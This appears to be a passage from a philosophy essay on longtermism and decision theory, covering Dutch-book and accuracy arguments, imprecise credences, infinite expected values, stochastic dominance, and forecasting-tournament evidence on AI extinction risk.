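Thornley argued that people who do not assign probabilities are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a hypothesis is true, and someone will buy or sell tickets on "at least 10²⁴ people" at 60 cents and on "at least 10¹⁶ people" at 50 cents. A bookmaker sells her the 10²⁴ ticket and buys the 10¹⁶ ticket from her, which leaves her 10 cents down. She loses only those 10 cents if both hypotheses are true, because the payments cancel, or if both are false, because neither ticket pays. If only the 10¹⁶ hypothesis is true, she must also pay out $1 and loses $1.10.

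The general theorem is that a person who buys and sells at a single price for each claim can avoid every such set of bets only if her prices obey the rules of probability. As a commenter pointed out to Thornley, this result depends on her being willing to both buy and sell at those prices. The theorem constrains any prices she quotes, but doesn't establish whether she must quote any.

Bradley identifies Complementarity as the assumption on which the betting argument depends. It is one of four conditions on an agent's preferences between bets that he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Complementarity requires that, at every price, she prefer one side of a bet to the other or be indifferent between them. Dominance requires her to prefer one bet to another if it never pays less. Transitivity requires that if she prefers one bet to a second, and the second to a third, she also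 prefers the first to the third. The package condition requires that if she prefers each bet in one set to its counterpart in another, she prefers the first set as a whole to the second. Bradley accepts these last three conditions but rejects Complementarity where the chances are themselves unknown.

His example is the urn with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue. A very cautious person might pay up to 30 cents for a $1 ticket on red but nothing for a ticket on yellow or blue, since there may be no marbles of that colour. Complementarity requires that if she won't pay a given price for a ticket on a colour, she must be willing to pay $1 minus that price for a ticket against it. She won't pay 10 cents for "yellow" or for "blue", so she must be willing to pay 90 cents each for "not yellow" and "not blue". She won't pay 40 cents for "red", so she must be willing to pay 60 cents for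 "not red". These three tickets cost $2.40. Whatever colour is drawn, exactly two of them win, so she gets back $2 and loses 40 cents.

Bradley replies that the bettor has no reason to buy the "not yellow" ticket. She refused to bet on yellow because she knew too little about it, which doesn't make her confident that the marble will be some other colour. Complementarity would be reasonable if she had strong evidence against yellow, but when she merely lacks evidence, she can decline both bets. This reply fits the far future well, because most of the doubt about a population of 10²⁴ comes from lack of evidence.

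Bradley proves that, without Complementarity, the most a person will pay for a ticket behaves like a lower probability and the least she will sell it for behaves like an upper probability. He also proves that if one claim entails another, neither price for the first can exceed the corresponding price for the second. A person who refuses to name a single price must therefore still respect the ordering of nested hypotheses.

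A cautious person can refuse some bets individually and still accept a sure gain when they are offered as a package. Suppose tickets on yellow and blue cost 10 cents each and a ticket on red costs 30 cents. Together they cost 50 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1. She would refuse the yellow and blue tickets if they were offered separately. But by Dominance she should take all three together, because every function in her representor gives the package the same gain of 50 cents.

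Another objection is that if we forced her to take one side of every bet, her prices would have to be probabilities. Bradley agrees, but doubts that the prices would reveal what she believes. For example, if we allowed her only prices of $0 and $1, she would have to bet as though she knew whether each claim was true. His defence covers bets she considers all at once, but Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses bets offered one after another to argue that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences.

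Even someone who quotes single prices gets little guidance from the theorem about which prices to choose. She could price the 10²⁴ ticket at 50 cents or at 10⁻³⁰ dollars, and no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from her as long as her other prices were consistent with that one.

### Accuracy

Thornley also warned that people without probabilities are "accuracy-dominated". This argument, which the philosopher James Joyce developed in 1998, considers inaccuracy instead of lost money. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a person's credence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.6 in a true claim has an inaccuracy of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

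We can compare the earlier badly ordered credences, 0.6 for at least 10²⁴ people and 0.5 for at least 10¹⁶, with a credence of 0.55 in each.

| Number of future people | Total penalty for 0.6 and 0.5 | Total penalty for 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁴ | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| At least 10¹⁶ but under 10²⁴ | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| Under 10¹⁶ | 0.61 | 0.605 |

The equal credences are more accurate in every case, so a person can know that 0.6 and 0.5 are a bad choice without knowing anything about the future. On this measure, a set of credences has an alternative that is more accurate in every case if and only if it breaks the rules of probability.

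The argument starts with a single number for each claim and rules out some combinations of numbers. To apply it to a range, we first need a way to score the range's accuracy. If we score the range from 0 to 1 by its least accurate member, it gets a penalty of 1 whether the claim is true or false. A credence of 0.5 gets 0.25 either way, so the range does worse. If we score the range by its most accurate member, it gets a penalty of 0 either way and does better. Neither method is obviously right, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one. Joyce himself later defended imprecise credences.

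### The claim that doubters are overconfident

In addition to his coherence argument, Thornley offered a betting argument. He called it extremely overconfident to give a probability below one in a billion to the hypothesis that humanity spreads into space and 10²⁴ people exist in the future. On the standard view of probability and action, someone with so low a credence would stake £1 billion against the hypothesis to win £2, assuming that each pound matters equally to her. At a credence of exactly one in a billion, the stake gives her an expected loss of £1 and the prize gives her an expected gain of almost £2, yet few people would accept the bet.

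If one in a billion really is the minimum credence to give to 10²⁴ future people, it strongly supports the longtermist's case. One billionth of 10²⁴ is 10¹⁵, the expected number of future people in the 2019 calculation, so the gift to AI safety is again worth 100,000 lives. Shivani's credence in 10²⁴ people could fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ before the nets did better. Thornley concluded that opponents of longtermism, rather than its supporters, need strong claims about the future, such as near-certainty that humanity will never settle space.

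However, refusing his bet does not commit a person to a minimum probability of one in a billion. Someone with a precise credence who refuses must have a credence of at least about two in a billion. Someone with imprecise credences may refuse even if only some functions in her representor assign a probability that high. From her refusal, we can infer only that her upper probability is at least about two in a billion. To learn about her lower probability, we would have to offer her the opposite bet, in which she wins £1 billion if 10²⁴ people exist and loses £2 if they don't. She may refuse that too. A commenter made a similar point when he asked at what odds Thornley would be equally happy to take either side. He suggested that if nobody could find such odds, probabilities might be of little use here.

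The bet is also strange to settle. A person who bets against 10²⁴ people wins only if humanity ends before reaching that number, which would leave nobody to collect the £2. The commenter imagined distant descendants transferring the money and saw no objective way to decide now who had made the better bet.

A comparison with coins avoids these difficulties and provides most of the support for Thornley's claim. The chance of 30 heads in a row is just under one in a billion. If Shivani is confident that 10²⁴ future people are more likely than 30 heads in a row, her lower probability is at least that high, which is the minimum Thornley needs. Many people would readily make this judgement. But it is a direct judgement about the far future that neither nesting nor coherence requires, and someone who follows Keynes can decline to make it.

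Another commenter argued that if it is overconfident to give tiny probabilities to good outcomes, it is also overconfident to dismiss the chance that efforts to help will backfire, for example by speeding up AI development more than they improve its safety. Thornley thought it overconfident to go below a probability of one in a billion, but a one-in-ten-billion chance of backfiring would be enough to cancel the benefit of Shivani's gift. Neither "the gift prevents a catastrophe" nor "the gift causes one" entails the other, so she can judge which is more likely only from what she knows about AI safety work.

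## When probabilities exist but the expected value does not

Nesting does not determine how probable each population threshold is. But someone who assigns a probability to every threshold has enough information to calculate the expected number of future people and to tell whether it is finite.

### From thresholds to expected population

Imagine numbering future people in order of birth. Person n will exist exactly when the total, N, is at least n, so the probability that there will be a person n is P(N ≥ n). Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of people:

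E(N) = P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + …

For example, if N is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, which is also the average of 1 and 3. The terms never increase, because the events are nested, but their total is finite only if they fall fast enough.

Suppose that if the world avoids an AI catastrophe, there will certainly be at least 10¹⁰ future people. Suppose also that for larger numbers, up to a cap of 10²⁴,

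P(N ≥ n) = (n/10¹⁰)^(−a)

Each time n grows tenfold, the probability falls by a factor of 10^a. That factor is about 12.6 if a is 1.1 and about 3.2 if a is 0.5. The first 10¹⁰ terms of the sum each equal 1, and an integral closely approximates the rest. If M is the cap divided by 10¹⁰, then for any a other than 1,

E(N) ≈ 10¹⁰ × [1 + (M^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)]

With the cap at 10²⁴, M is 10¹⁴. The bracketed term is about 10.6 if a is 1.1 and about 20 million if a is 0.5.

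| | a = 1.1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 10¹¹ people | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Probability of at least 10¹⁶ people | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| Probability of at least 10²⁴ people | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected people, cap of 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Expected people, cap of 10²⁶ | 1.07 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Expected people, no cap | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | infinite |

Raising the cap a hundredfold adds about 1% to the expectation if a is 1.1, but multiplies it by ten if a is 0.5. The difference comes from how much each tenfold band of population, such as 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ or 10¹¹ to 10¹², adds to the sum. If a is 1.1, each band adds about 0.8 times as much as the band before, so the total approaches a limit as the cap rises. If a is 0.5, each band adds about 3.2 times as much as the last, and half of the 2 × 10¹⁷ comes from the one-in-ten-million chance that the population reaches the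 cap. If a is exactly 1, every band adds the same 2.3 × 10¹⁰ people. Without a cap, the sum therefore diverges whenever a is 1 or less.

Both curves are consistent with the ordering of nested hypotheses. If Shivani's representor contains both, it leaves her expected population undetermined within a factor of about two million. A gift that lowered the risk by 10⁻¹¹ would be worth about one life on the first curve, fewer than the nets save, and about two million lives on the second.

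She could exclude the first curve by accepting Thornley's claim that the probability of 10²⁴ people is at least one in a billion. But for a curve of this form to give that probability, a must be about 0.64 or less, so her expected population would depend heavily on the cap.

### St Petersburg, Pasadena and a choice of dinner

The St Petersburg game, which dates from the eighteenth century, is the standard example of an infinite expected value. A gambler tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, since 1/2 × $2 = $1, 1/4 × $4 = $1, and so on without end. Doubling the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much, so the game corresponds to a population curve with an a of 1. If the casino could pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game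 would be worth only $41, and each doubling of the casino's funds would add another dollar.

An infinite expected value still gives some guidance, because it exceeds every finite one. But we cannot use expected value to rank two games if it is infinite for both. If a second casino paid a dollar more for every result, its game would be better, but both games would have infinite expected value.

The expected number of people can be infinite, but it doesn't depend on the order in which the terms are added, because none of them is negative. The order can matter when some outcomes are bad, as in the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004. The gains and the losses in that game each add up to infinity, so reordering the terms can produce any total. To make the total approach 100, for example, one adds gains until the running total passes 100, subtracts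 a loss, adds gains until it passes 100 again, and so on.

Few people expect to play such a game, but a tiny chance of playing it is enough to cause trouble. Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, consider someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. Suppose she thinks there is some probability p that ordering pizza will lead to a Pasadena game. The expected value of pizza is then

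(1 − p) × (value of pizza alone) + p × (value of pizza + 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

Even if p is 10⁻³⁰, the gains add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The expected value of pizza is therefore undefined, and pizza is neither better nor worse than Chinese food. The expected value of Chinese food is also undefined if that meal might lead to the game.

Colyvan and Hájek add that the rules of probability permit a positive probability p of facing the game, and that it is unclear what evidence could ever reduce p to zero. Masrani treats probability as a tool, so he is willing to assume that he won't face the game. But someone who thinks rationality requires a credence in every claim has to explain why her credence that she will face the game is exactly zero.

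### Wilkinson's model of the distant future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (*Ergo*, 2026), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that humanity's prospects may really have this form. The paper combines three principles that many longtermists accept: a life has the same value whenever and wherever someone lives it, the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and one option is better than another if it has higher expected value.

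Wilkinson's simpler argument is that someone might play a Pasadena game for moral stakes at some time in the future, but he does not put much weight on it. Perhaps we know that nobody will ever play such a game, and should take that knowledge into account before assigning probabilities. And even if no size of future deserves a probability of zero, some conceivable distributions over sizes might deserve one.

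The argument he prefers starts from a time t, perhaps a thousand or a billion years from now, after which our evidence supports no specific predictions. If our descendants survive until then, they may live in separate clusters, for example in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry them so far apart that no disaster could spread from one cluster to another. If ten isolated clusters each had a 10% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that all ten would die out in that century would be one in ten billion.

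Wilkinson assumes that each cluster has some chance of dying out in a given period and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. The total value after t is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan. That value might be positive or negative, depending on whether the average life is good or bad, and he begins by treating these as equally likely.

If each cluster has a 2% chance of dying out per century and a 1% chance of founding another, a single cluster leads to a total of about 100 cluster-centuries on average. This average is one divided by the difference between the two rates, so it grows without limit as they approach each other. When the rates are equal, the probability of exceeding a given total falls like the population curve with an a of 0.5 and no cap. When founding is more likely than dying out, there is a chance that the clusters never all die out, which would make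 the total infinite. Wilkinson sets infinite totals aside and uses a simpler distribution, which he calls the Aquila game, whose probabilities fall similarly slowly in both directions.

The positive side of the Aquila game adds an infinite amount to the expected value and the negative side subtracts an infinite amount, so the game has no expected value. As in the pizza example, any positive probability of such a future leaves the whole prospect without an expected value, whatever other models one considers. Under expected value theory alone, Shivani could not say that the nets are better than burning the money, or even that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same effects are equally good.

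Wilkinson answers three objections. The first is that a single disaster could destroy every cluster at once, so isolation would give less protection. He replies that we cannot be certain such a disaster is physically possible. The second is that future lives are more likely to be good than bad. He replies that this makes the distribution lean to one side, but each side still adds up to infinity. The third is that endless growth is physically impossible. He replies that we do not know this, and that the game does not require an infinitely long future, since an infinite total has probability zero in it. The last point is correct, but the game does require finite totals with no upper limit. If we knew of any maximum, however large, the expected value would be finite again.

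### Extending expected value theory

One response is to give up risk neutrality. If extra value counts for less and less in the best outcomes, and extra disvalue for less and less in the worst, the positive and negative parts of the expected value can both become finite. Wilkinson objects that we would be choosing an attitude to risk just to make the expected value exist, and that there are strong independent arguments for risk neutrality.

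He looks instead for a rule that matches expected value theory where expected values exist and also ranks options where they don't. One candidate, Relative Expectation Theory, lines up two options' outcomes from worst to best, subtracts one from the other at each point, and averages the differences. If Shivani could save a child without changing the prospects of the far future, every difference would equal the value of saving the child, so the theory would rank saving the child higher. But it does not rank options when one of them changes the probability of extinction, as a gift to AI safety is supposed to do.

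Another option is to value a game at its average payment over a very large number of plays. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran showed that the Pasadena game has such a value, called a weak expectation (Bartha 2016, *Making Do Without Expectations*). The Aquila game has none, because its average does not approach a fixed value however many times one plays.

Wilkinson's own proposal is Invariant Value Theory. We cut off the worst 1% and the best 1% of an option's probability distribution, calculate the expected value of what remains, then repeat with smaller and smaller cuts, always equal at both ends. If the results approach a limit, that limit is the option's value. The Aquila game is symmetric, so the good and bad outcomes that remain after each cut cancel out, and its value is zero. To compare options that have no limit of their own, Wilkinson lines up their outcomes as before and applies the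 cuts to the differences.

The extended theory's ranking of Shivani's options depends on whether the distant future leans towards good or bad lives. If good and bad futures are equally likely and equally extreme, reducing extinction risk adds no long-run value, so the nets are better. If the future leans towards good lives, reducing extinction risk is better than any finite benefit to people now alive, and Shivani should prefer the AI gift to the nets whether it lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ or by 10⁻⁵⁰. If the future leans towards bad lives, the same gift is worse than doing nothing. Her estimate of the size of the effect, which mattered so much in the original calculation, becomes irrelevant. The ranking depends only on her judgements about whether the gift makes survival more likely and whether survival would be good.

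Wilkinson finds the priority over finite benefits counterintuitive, but thinks that any faithful extension of expected value theory will share it. His theory also violates a principle called Independence. Under Independence, if you prefer pizza to Chinese food, you should still prefer to order pizza when a coin toss decides whether you get your order or a bowl of soup that is the same whichever you order. Wilkinson replies that no theory that handles these prospects can keep Independence without giving up some other very plausible condition.

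The equal cuts may also seem arbitrary, because removing twice as much probability from the bottom as from the top would give some options different values. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetric distribution the value at its centre, a result he thinks anyone attracted to expected value theory should accept. This is a good reason to use equal cuts if one already wants to be neutral about risk. He also grants that this theory might fail too under some more complicated model of the future.

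### Infinite worlds

The Aquila game has no infinitely good or bad outcomes. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, consider a universe that contains infinite value. If infinitely many good lives exist in distant galaxies, neither saving 2.9 people nor saving 10¹⁵ changes the total.

Their first remedy is to compare worlds location by location before adding anything up. Each column below is a location, which could be a person or a region of space and time.

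| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both worlds have infinite total value, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend this to uncertain options by comparing the probability of each level of value at each location. A location doesn't affect the comparison if its probabilities are the same under every option.

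Current physics gives some reason to think that we can affect only a finite region, because no influence travels faster than light and the universe is heading towards heat death, a state in which life as we know it cannot continue. But some versions of the standard cosmological model imply that random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains forever after that. Shivani's gift might change which brains appear, but she has no evidence about how, so their probabilities are the same for either gift and she can ignore these brains.

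She can't ignore the possibility that our descendants will learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations. Because they might, lowering the risk of extinction makes infinitely many future lives slightly more likely. If all those lives would be good, this strengthens the case for AI safety, since an infinite benefit outweighs any finite one. But if infinitely many would be good and infinitely many bad, the place-by-place sum has no settled total, and the options may be incomparable.

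Stronger principles might settle such cases, but any theory has limits. If a world has exactly one location at each integer value, raising the value at every location by one improves every location but leaves the world with the same collection of values. So we cannot hold both that improving every location makes a world better and that it doesn't matter which location has which value.

Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that infinite worlds will either leave the usual case for longtermism intact or undermine it through widespread incomparability, and that nobody can yet say which with confidence. They suspect that the greater challenge comes from finite effects with no upper limit and no finite expected value, as in Wilkinson's Aquila game.

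### Capping the size of the future

In the thread under Masrani's post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that every expected value would be defined again if we were certain that the accessible universe and its lifespan were finite. He thought the technical objection did not capture the critics' real concern, because they would presumably still object to Shivani's estimate in that case.

The reply requires certainty that there is a limit, since any remaining chance of an Aquila game would make the expected value undefined again. Even that certainty isn't enough if Shivani has no idea how high the limit could be. The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected value even though every prize is finite. Shivani needs a particular maximum that she is sure the future cannot exceed, and on the slower population curve her answer would then depend on which maximum she chose.

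Cotton-Barratt also doubted that discounting the future would solve the problem. Suppose Shivani counts each year's lives 1% less than the previous year's. A population that grows by 2% a year forever would still have an infinite discounted total, so the problem remains if she gives that possibility any credence.

His more important reply was that the case for considering long-term effects does not depend on the very largest futures. He expected it to hold even if their size were artificially capped, and Shivani's 2019 figures support this. If she counted only the first 10¹³ people in the vast future she thought 1% likely, lowering the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ would still be worth ten lives. The nets would do equal good only if the cap were lowered to 2.9 × 10¹² people, or about 29,000 years at ten billion people per century.

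She can adopt such a cap without believing that larger futures are impossible, because it is a decision about what to count. But once the cap is reached, further happy lives add no value, which conflicts with the principle that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its lives. The reply also assumes the 10⁻¹⁰ and the 1%. Cotton-Barratt himself did not want longtermists to base decisions on literal calculations of expected future lives, and suggested Tarsney's work on stochastic dominance as a possible improvement.

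### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of success, it is at least as likely to do at least that well, and for some level it is more likely to. This test requires no expected values. A Pasadena game with a dollar added to every result dominates the original, and saving a child dominates doing nothing if the prospects of the far future are otherwise the same.

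The test alone cannot settle Shivani's choice, because the nets give a far higher probability of saving at least one life, while the AI gift gives a higher probability of saving at least a million. Tarsney (2018) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that the comparison can change if a person cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is apart from her own choice. He calls this background uncertainty.

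Suppose you can either save one life for certain or toss a fair coin and save three lives if it lands heads. The toss has the higher expected value, 1.5 lives, but doesn't dominate, because it might save nobody. Now pick any target for the total value in the world, measured in lives. Only the certain option reaches the target if the rest of the world falls short by one life or less and the coin lands tails. Only the toss reaches it if the rest falls short by between one and three lives and the coin lands heads. Heads and tails are equally likely, but if you are unsure about the total value in the rest of the world by thousands of lives, the second shortfall is about twice as likely as the first, because it covers twice the range. The toss is therefore more likely to reach the target. Provided that the probabilities you assign to extreme values don't fall too quickly, this is true for every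 target, so the toss dominates.

The same reasoning is less favourable to long shots. Suppose the AI gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving a vast number of people. For the gift to match the nets' chance of reaching a given target, the rest of the world must be about ten billion times as likely to fall short by between 2.9 lives and the number the gift could save as to fall short by 2.9 lives or less. That can hold for every target only if Shivani's background uncertainty extends over tens of billions of lives. If the gift's chance of success were 10⁻³⁰, her uncertainty would have to extend over more than 10³⁰ lives, and increasing the number of people the gift could save would not lower that requirement.

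Tarsney shows more generally that, with enough background uncertainty, any option with higher expected value stochastically dominates its rival. More uncertainty is needed when the option's advantage depends on smaller chances of more extreme payoffs. He concludes that stochastic dominance can recover most ordinary expected-value reasoning while leaving extreme long shots optional. A donor's uncertainty about how much happiness and suffering the universe contains might well be enough to make a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of an extreme payoff compelling, but probably not a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance.

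On this approach, unlike Wilkinson's, the size of the change in risk still matters. But Tarsney assumes that a person can assign a precise probability to every possibility relevant to her decision. Shivani could use his test if her only problem were an undefined expected value. If her credences are imprecise, though, the AI gift may be dominant under one function in her representor but not under another.

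## Forecasting records and surveys on catastrophe from AI

Tarsney's test needs precise probabilities. Whether people can supply them is partly an empirical question, because researchers can compare a forecaster's probabilities with what later happens. If the precision of forecasts about human affairs carried no information, rounding them off would not make them less accurate.

### Rounding forecasts over a few months

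Friedman, Baker and colleagues tried this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed.

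The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared penalty from the accuracy argument, so a lower score is better. They then divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and scored the forecasts again.

Rounding forecasts can worsen or improve their scores. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to each of a hundred events. Rounding into three bins changes each forecast to 83.3%. If 95 of the events happen, her average score worsens from 0.048 to 0.061. If only 83 happen, she was overconfident, and rounding improves her score from 0.156 to 0.141. The table shows how much rounding worsened scores on average for three groups. The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year.

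| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Worsening with seven bins | With three bins | With two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' average losses are so large partly because many of their original scores were close to zero, which makes a small absolute loss a large percentage. Their median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%, which is still a lot of lost information. The questions were about one-off political events, many without an obvious statistical model, and people's numerical forecasts were better than vaguer judgements would have been. This is evidence against the view that subjective probabilities about politics are meaningless in general.

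The superforecasters' record is weaker evidence for precise credences. Dividing the probability scale into more than about 11 bins, each about nine percentage points wide, made no detectable difference to the average superforecaster's accuracy. A forecaster whose credence covered a range of a few points might have scored just as well by reporting a number from that range.

The results were also less clear at the bottom of the scale, where many people would put an AI catastrophe. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts below about 14%, the median Brier score improved slightly. Only the superforecasters clearly lost accuracy from this rounding. Equal bins are also poorly suited to such small numbers, since they treat 1% and 0.1% as the same forecast. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* suggests instead converting probabilities to log odds and disturbing them by larger and larger amounts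 until the scores become significantly worse. On that scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%.

Such a test, however, needs a great many outcomes when the probabilities are small. Among 500 independent events, we would expect five to happen if each had a probability of 1%, and probably none or one if each had a probability of 0.1%. To check whether a forecaster can recognise a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, we would need billions of resolved questions.

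### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Evidence about longer horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined historical forecasts and found that they were often too vague to judge later. Others depend on data that are private, untrustworthy or hard to find.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses a small set of forecasts that avoided this problem. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, including successful secessions. All of these questions had answers by 2022. The base-rate column in the table shows the score a forecaster would have received by assigning every country the actual frequency of changes, which nobody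 could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts beat the non-experts by 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. But only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the result depends on a few correct judgements. On borders, expertise made no significant difference, and scores worsened with longer horizons 2.5 times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. By 25 years, both groups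 were only a little better than the base rate.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in tenths, so 65% of the answers were zero. They also acknowledge choosing slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Their study shows that forecasts on some political topics remain informative after 25 years, which a thorough sceptic would have denied, but it doesn't establish how common such topics are.

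Tetlock and colleagues asked a question about nuclear war that is closer to the AI case. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 11% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had occurred before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 over the two resolved horizons against the non-experts' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can never learn from a single run of history whether the annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller.

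We can still check whether forecasts are consistent with each other. If the risk is constant and the years are independent, an annual probability f gives a probability of 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ over T years, so 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. The experts gave an average of 11% over 25 years, which implies 37% over a hundred, close to their average answer of 40%. The non-experts' 18% implies 55%, but they answered 42%. The check is rough, because it uses group averages and the risk need not be constant. As with bets and nested hypotheses, coherence also doesn't determine how high the probability should be, since forecasts based on a constant risk of one in a trillion per year would pass the same check.

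### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the probabilities of disasters that could threaten humanity. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts, most of them on a particular risk. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gave the main results. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

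| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The institute had expected the opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), described the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that both would converge on good predictions. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute acknowledged that, on the questions with the widest initial gaps, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

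Medians hide most of the disagreement. Among nonzero answers, the 95th-percentile estimates of annual extinction risk were at least 66,000 times the 5th-percentile estimates. Participants with very different precise credences would produce the same data as participants with imprecise ones, so this spread is not by itself a representor. An observer could treat it as their own range of credence only if they gave weight to all these opinions and had no reason to favour some over others.

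The gap between the two medians matters fairly little to Shivani's choice. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, and that 10¹⁵ future lives are at stake. On those assumptions, her $10,000 would save an expected 3 million lives if the risk of extinction from AI is 3%, and 380,000 if it is 0.38%. Either figure is far above the 2.9 lives from nets. Her choice depends more on how much the grant would lower the risk and how many people would live if humanity survived, and the medians don't cover either.

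Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figures therefore reflect opinion before the technology became familiar, and quoting them as experts' current views would be misleading.

### How the short-run questions resolved

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whose forecasts for 2100 to trust by seeing who did well on questions about earlier years. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

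| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extrapolated the current trend.

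The first table gives some reason to discount a low estimate of the risk if that estimate rested on an expectation of slow progress, but it falls short of vindicating the experts. A single trend, the rapid improvement of large language models, drove all four results, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests. A forecaster who is right about how fast AI improves can also still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

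The institute ranked participants by their accuracy on the short-run questions and compared the ranking with their estimates of several long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So short-run skill has so far not helped to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

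### Why sceptics and the concerned disagree

The institute ran a smaller study to test whether the two groups disagreed merely because they had failed to hear each other's arguments, in which case more discussion should have helped. It chose 22 participants because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

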